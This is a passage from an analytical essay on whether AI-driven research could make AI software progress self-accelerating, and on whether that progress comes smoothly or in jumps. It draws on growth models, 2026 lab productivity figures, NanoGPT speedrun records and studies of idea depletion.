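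Individual parts of the software may have much lower limits on improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If it already uses 50 percent of the chip's capacity, it can improve by a factor of two at most. Similarly, suppose training requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, overall efficiency would only double.

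If the distribution of ideas has a thin tail, the acceleration ends even when there is no limit on how good ideas can be, unless researchers can keep combining ideas. When the frontier of an exponential distribution rises from 5 times the average draw to 10 times, each new draw becomes about 150 times less likely to set a record, while the number of AI researchers only doubles. No value of λ that economists consider plausible can make up for this.

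When the gains from several searches multiply, growth can accelerate for a while even if the draws have a thin tail. If ten components each improve through exponential draws and λ is 1, the growth rate rises until the frontier in every component reaches nine times the average draw, then falls. An early acceleration would therefore be consistent with either a Pareto or a thin tail.

### Forecasts of the speed-up

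Davidson and Houlden put most of these effects into one simulation. It starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, and it keeps the number of chips fixed.

Davidson and Houlden first estimate how much this would speed up software progress. Their equation gives computing power and thinking a weight of one half each and sets λ at 0.6. Thirty times as many researchers then make progress 30^0.3, or 2.8x, as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5x, because faster thinking doesn't add duplicated work. Multiplying the two gives 15x. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10x to 28x. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2x to 32x with a median of 8x, partly because weaker AI will already have made the easier improvements by then.

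They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. This value already includes the weight on thinking, so the threshold is 1. They start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, double it because better software also makes AI smarter, and raise it again for gains made after the main training run. They then lower it to account for the fixed number of chips and the approaching ceiling. Several of these steps change the result by a factor of nearly two, and the evidence for them is thin. The median also depends on giving thinking a weight of one half. With the one third that Ho and Whitfill used, and everything else in the equation unchanged, the median would be 0.8.

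The simulations give about a 60 percent chance that AI will make more than three years' worth of progress at recent rates in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it will make more than ten years' worth. Davidson and Houlden say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress in one year would require six years' worth of software progress.

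Most of this forecast seems to come from the initial speed-up. At the median values, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, and progress begins to slow once training efficiency has risen by a few factors of ten. If the initial speed-up lasted a year without changing, it would have to be above 6x to give three years of progress and above 20x to give ten. Under the forecast's assumptions, the chance of a speed-up above 6x is 60 percent and the chance of one above 20x is 17 percent. The full simulation gives a 57 percent chance of three years of progress and an 18 percent chance of ten, so on balance the feedback changes the forecast very little. The 8x estimate of the initial speed-up is therefore the first thing to check if the forecast seems wrong.

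The number of chips would probably not stay fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, add chip research and the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more chips. Growth then accelerates without limit if

0.5 × fA + fY + fS + 5 × fh > 1

Each f is the share of work that AI does: fS in software research, fh in chip research, fA in all other research and fY in producing goods and services. The weights come mainly from the returns to research in each area. Chip research has the highest weight because β for chips is about 0.2, which gives an r of 5.

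Automating all software research would bring the sum only to the threshold. Automating half of software research, a tenth of chip research and a twentieth of production would bring it to 1.05. This result depends mostly on the weight of 5 for chip research, which reflects decades in which people built larger and larger chip factories. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their equations have no bottlenecks, since one input can always replace another. If computing power or electricity limits AI research in the way Benjamin Jones describes, the condition no longer holds.

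### Evidence from 2026

Laboratories have begun to publish evidence on how much AI contributes to their research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 on a benchmark that tests whether they can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, and they reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

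Lines of code exaggerate the gain in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude, the company's AI model, writes it. If writing code had been half of an engineer's work and became 8 times as fast, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. In April, Anthropic reported a gain of about 4x with its Claude Mythos Preview model. These figures are workers' own estimates of their output when using AI, while the growth equation needs total research effort.

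Cunningham and colleagues use such reports to calculate whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Acceleration continues without outside help if

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

where 6.5 is the number of index points gained when the logarithm of software efficiency rises by 1. With r = 1, each index point has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since companies introduced coding agents is 9 percent, and rising.

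At 9 percent, the left side is about 0.6. Each improvement in software then leads to further improvements 0.6 times as large, which lead to others 0.36 times as large as the original, and so on. The long-run total is about 2.4 times the original improvement, measured in doublings, but the process doesn't sustain itself.

This conclusion assumes r is 1. If research effort triples every year and software efficiency grows more than about 6.5x a year, r is above 1.7 and 9 percent is enough. Epoch AI's estimate of 10x a year would already put AI research past the threshold. If efficiency grows 2.5x a year, the requirement rises to 18 percent. So uncertainty about past software progress matters as much here as uncertainty about how much AI helps researchers.

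Two of the paper's coauthors describe the calibration as "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They list several possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and skills that help with AI research but little else, but find the evidence for none of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI could also become much better at making AI software more efficient without improving as quickly at other work. In that case the acceleration would show up in training costs long before it affected the economy.

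Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is more doubtful. He is quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement (the usual name for this feedback), and expects shortages of data and computing power to impede it. Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI multiplies the output of people who still set the direction, or AI improves itself without them. According to The Decoder, the company considers a stall unlikely and places itself on the second path.

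Budget data could help settle whether progress will become self-sustaining. The gain in research effort per index point depends on how much each point adds to the value of an AI researcher and on AI agents' share of research spending. With r = 1 and the published estimates of the added value, progress would become self-sustaining only if agents accounted for at least half of all research spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that share at any company.

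## Would AI software progress be smooth or lumpy?

The forecasts in the previous section treat software progress as a smooth curve. Growth models can treat progress as smooth because they average over thousands of products, each of which improves in jumps. AI software has fewer separate parts, and a few innovations may have produced most of its gains, so its efficiency could stay flat for a while and then jump.

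### A single search

Suppose all progress in AI software came from one search with β = 1, and the research stock doubled every year. Each doubling has a 50% chance of producing no new record, so software would not improve in half of all years.

The frontier rises at least y-fold in a year if the best new draw would still win after every old draw became y times better. With Pareto draws, that has the same effect as having y^β times as many old draws, so the chance of a rise this large is

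1 / (1 + y^β)

With β = 1, the frontier at least doubles in one year out of three and rises at least tenfold in one year out of 11. On average it grows as fast as if it doubled every year, but few individual years have growth close to a doubling.

Faster growth in research makes long pauses rarer. At Ho and Whitfill's estimated growth rate of 1.15 a year, the research stock becomes 3.2 times as large each year, so the chance of a year without progress is 32 percent and the chance of two in a row is 10 percent.

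In Jones's formula, the frontier deviates from its trend by a random factor, ε^(−1/β). The logarithm of ε has a standard deviation of 1.28, so the logarithm of the frontier has a standard deviation of 1.28/β. One standard deviation is therefore a factor of 3.6 above or below the trend at β = 1, and a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.64.

Having more companies doesn't smooth progress if they all search for the same thing. Ten equally active companies amount to one search with ten times as many draws, so the industry's best result fluctuates as much as a single company's. The companies would also differ widely in efficiency. At β = 1, a company in the luckiest 5 percent would be at least 58 times as efficient as one in the unluckiest 5 percent. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), developers differ by up to 61x in the computing power they need to reach a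 given capability. Luck could explain a gap of that size, but so could differences in the kinds of models they build.

### Averaging over components

Combining different searches smooths progress. Suppose efficiency is the product of 100 equally weighted components, each with its own search and a tail exponent of 100, which gives the product an exponent of 1. Lucky and unlucky components partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of log efficiency falls to 1.28/√100, or about 0.13, which is a factor of 1.14. With ten components and the same exponent for the product, the factor is 1.5.

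These figures follow from Jones's formula, but Jones doesn't give them, and nobody has measured them for AI. They assume that the distributions have Pareto tails and never change, and that luck in one component doesn't affect the others.

The gains from AI innovations vary widely. Researchers measure each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computing power the old method would need to match the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured this by removing parts of a small modern transformer one at a time, and most parts gave a gain of less than 1.5x. Replacing the LSTM, an earlier design for language models, with the transformer gave a gain of about 77x at the computing budgets of 2017 and 352x at those of 2023.

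Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360x. In logarithms, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of it, a better balance between model size and training text for 16 percent, and everything else for 12 percent. If we treat these shares as the weights of independent searches, progress is only as smooth as with 1.8 equally weighted searches, and at β = 1 one standard deviation in the total gain is a factor of 2.6. This probably overstates the lumpiness, because a search can end up with a large share of the gains through luck. The transformer's gain of 352x is also an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters.

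The components aren't fully independent either. Switching from the LSTM to a transformer with all the tested improvements gave a 7.9x gain at small scale, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies frequently find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. A single Pareto tail is hard to fit to all three sizes. If half of all gains were below 1.2x, β would be 3.8 and only about one gain in 6,300 would reach 10x. Amodei gave no exact frequencies, but the large gains may come from a different kind of search.

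*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which Josephson coauthored, separates innovations that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of computing power. Three innovations that help at any scale together produced a gain of about 3.5x on a model with 165 million parameters. The transformer, which needs a lot of computing power to help, produced a gain of 10x to 50x at large scale.

### Seventy-seven small records

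At a fixed small scale, progress looks much more even. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. On average, each record increased speed by about 4.6 percent. Fairly simple ideas, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, produced about 21x of the 31x speedup.

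Draws from a single fixed distribution can't plausibly account for the contest's 77 records. A million draws would produce 14 records on average, and an average of 77 would take about 10^33 draws. So either the contest combines many separate searches or its distribution improves as people build on earlier entries, and probably both are true. The records cover everything from model design to low-level code, and each is a new version of the same training program.

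*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay by Hans Gundlach, estimates from the contest that efficiency at this scale has grown by about 1.6x a year since 2019. None of the contest's innovations is clearly among the few whose gains grow strongly with scale, so smooth progress in small models is weak evidence of how smooth progress is in the largest ones.

### The pause after a breakthrough

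A breakthrough can be a lucky draw from an unchanging distribution of ideas, or it can change the distribution. The two look the same on the day of the discovery but different a few years later.

Suppose that in the single search with β = 1 and a research stock that doubles every year, a draw puts the frontier at ten times its trend. If the distribution is fixed, very few later draws can beat it. The median wait for another record is 3.7 years, compared with one year in the average case, and the trend catches up in the meantime. If the breakthrough also makes every later draw ten times better, because researchers now start from it, the median wait is only 14 months and the gain is permanent. The table shows the geometric mean of the lead over the old trend.

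| Years after the breakthrough | Fixed distribution | Later draws ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10x | 10x |
| 1 | 5.3x | 8.2x |
| 3 | 1.8x | 8.8x |
| 5 | 1.0x | 9.7x |
| 10 | 1.0x | 10x |

When progress comes from many components, a pause in one is hard to see because the others keep improving. The test works best for an innovation that makes up a large share of total progress, as the transformer did.

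The evidence on whether progress paused after the transformer is ambiguous. At a small, fixed scale, Gundlach's experiments imply gains of about 1.6x a year from 2012 to 2023, but only 2.85x in total between 2019 and 2023, or 1.3x a year. This looks like the pause that a fixed distribution predicts. The speedrun data imply 6.8x over the same four years, or 1.6x a year, with no pause. Gundlach suspects that some of the speedrun tricks don't carry over to other models and that the experiments missed some innovations.

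Growth in computing power also hid the jump by spreading the transformer's gains over many years. Measured efficiency growth depends on the baseline too. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design, mixture of experts. Their efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary transformers.

GPT-4 is a possible example of a lucky draw. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release, much longer than any model since. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. A fixed distribution predicts such a long wait after an outlier. But rivals may have needed a year to catch up, and the index measures capability, which depends on computing power as well as software.

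### Did reasoning models change the trend?

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, would have needed about 10x as much computing power in training to match its reasoning counterparts, with a range from 1x to 100x. A comparison of Claude models suggests that training and longer thinking when answering each contributed roughly 3x.

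AI progress sped up, whereas a lucky draw from a fixed distribution should have been followed by a pause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that two separate straight lines fit three of four measures of capability better than a single line. According to Epoch AI, by September 2026 the index had risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

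This looks more like the start of a new search than a single lucky draw. Training models to reason was new, so its frontier was low and improvements were easy to find, as they were when breeders in Barbados started a new set of crosses. But companies also moved more computing power into this kind of training, which could raise scores even without better ideas.

The timing is evidence against the idea that reasoning models caused the change. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, started to rise faster in February or March 2024. OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September, and several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend.

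*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will already take up a large share of computing budgets. If that happens, the faster period will have been a temporary gain from a search that had only recently begun or from companies' one-time shift of computing power into it.

### Do breakthroughs use up ideas?

A breakthrough might also leave researchers with worse draws than before. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that this is happening in AI. They analyzed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and counted a noun in a title or abstract as an idea if at least ten papers used it in a given year and at least ten used it the next. An idea is new the first time it meets this threshold and dead after three years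 without meeting it.

The share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the deep learning boom, and again after the transformer in 2017, but declined after each rise. The number of ideas in use reached a higher level each time, then fell slightly after AlexNet and much more after the transformer. Lu and colleagues see another decline starting during the current cycle, that of large language models, but say they have too little data since 2022 to make a definitive claim. They find the same rise and fall in structural biology after high-resolution electron microscopy and after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

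They attribute this to researchers concentrating on fewer topics. Their measure of how unevenly papers are spread across topics, a Gini coefficient, was flat for decades and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 between 2017 and 2025. More than half of the researchers who changed subfields moved into AI. If breakthroughs combine ideas from outside the current approach, a field in which everyone works on that approach will have fewer ideas to combine. In a sampling model, researchers' draws become more alike, so the same number of researchers makes fewer effective draws.

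Counting words is a weak test of this. A word counts the same whether the technique behind it saves 1 percent or 90 percent of computing power, and a field can become more efficient without adding any vocabulary. Lu and colleagues fit a six-parameter curve to each cycle, but the cycle between AlexNet and the transformer lasted only about six years, with one observation a year. A curve that flexible can fit almost any series that short. Ideas from the latest years are also hard to count, because an idea qualifies only if papers use it again the following year, and the data end in December 2025.

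The speedrun provides some evidence against depletion. A third of the records since January 2025 used an idea invented in the contest, compared with one of the first 20. The speedrun also shows that a pause can be mistaken for exhaustion. According to *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the contest seemed to have run its course after a 15x improvement in about eight months, but the record time then fell by another 20 percent. This is a small contest at one scale, though, and its participants could draw on decades of published research.

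### Forecasting from a lumpy record

A one-time gain can make the returns to software research, r, look much higher than they are. Suppose software usually becomes 3x as efficient each year, and a breakthrough adds another 3x in one year, for a total of 9x. Dividing that year's growth rate by Ho and Whitfill's growth rate for research effort gives an r of 1.9 instead of 0.96, enough to change a forecast from slowing progress to rapid acceleration.

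If the distribution is fixed, the extra 3x disappears over the following years, so the long-run average of 3x a year is the right basis for a forecast. If the breakthrough improved all later draws, growth still returns to 3x a year, but from a level 3x higher. Growth of 9x continues only if the breakthrough also made the search faster, for example because AI systems now do more of the research.

Depletion would be hard to distinguish from a fixed distribution at first. Suppose the tenfold breakthrough in the example also halves the number of useful draws researchers make from then on. The average lead over the old trend is then 5.1x after one year and 1.5x after three, close to the 5.3x and 1.8x for a fixed distribution. After five years, efficiency is about 40 percent below the old trend, and it eventually settles at half the old trend.

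In this example, depletion lowers the level of efficiency but not its long-run growth. Growth falls permanently only if attention keeps narrowing. If research effort doubles every year while the share of useful draws falls by a fifth each year, the flow of useful draws grows only 1.6x a year. At β = 1, efficiency eventually also grows 1.6x a year instead of 2x.

The uncertainty of a long-range forecast also depends on whether the distribution is fixed. If it is, luck matters as much in ten years as it does today, because a frontier that gets ahead by luck tends to return to the trend. If every record improves later draws, as in *Innovation as a search process*, deviations accumulate. For a single search that doubles every year on average at β = 1, one standard deviation after ten years is a factor of 3.6 if the distribution is fixed and 41 if records improve later draws. With 100 components,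 the factors are 1.14 and 1.45.

Forecasts also depend on whether AI systems doing research on a fixed number of chips can find the rare large gains. Josephson argues that those gains usually appear only with a lot of computing power, which makes a software intelligence explosion less likely. Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips.

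So far, the public evidence on AI agents comes from small gains. METR found four speedrun records credited partly to AI agents. All four were based on fairly simple ideas, but so were recent human records. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) estimated that a further 1 percent improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour, and that agents became less cost-effective than people once the budget passed a point somewhere between zero and $3,000. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a version of the contest that limits changes mainly to the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model during training. They cut training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2 percent.
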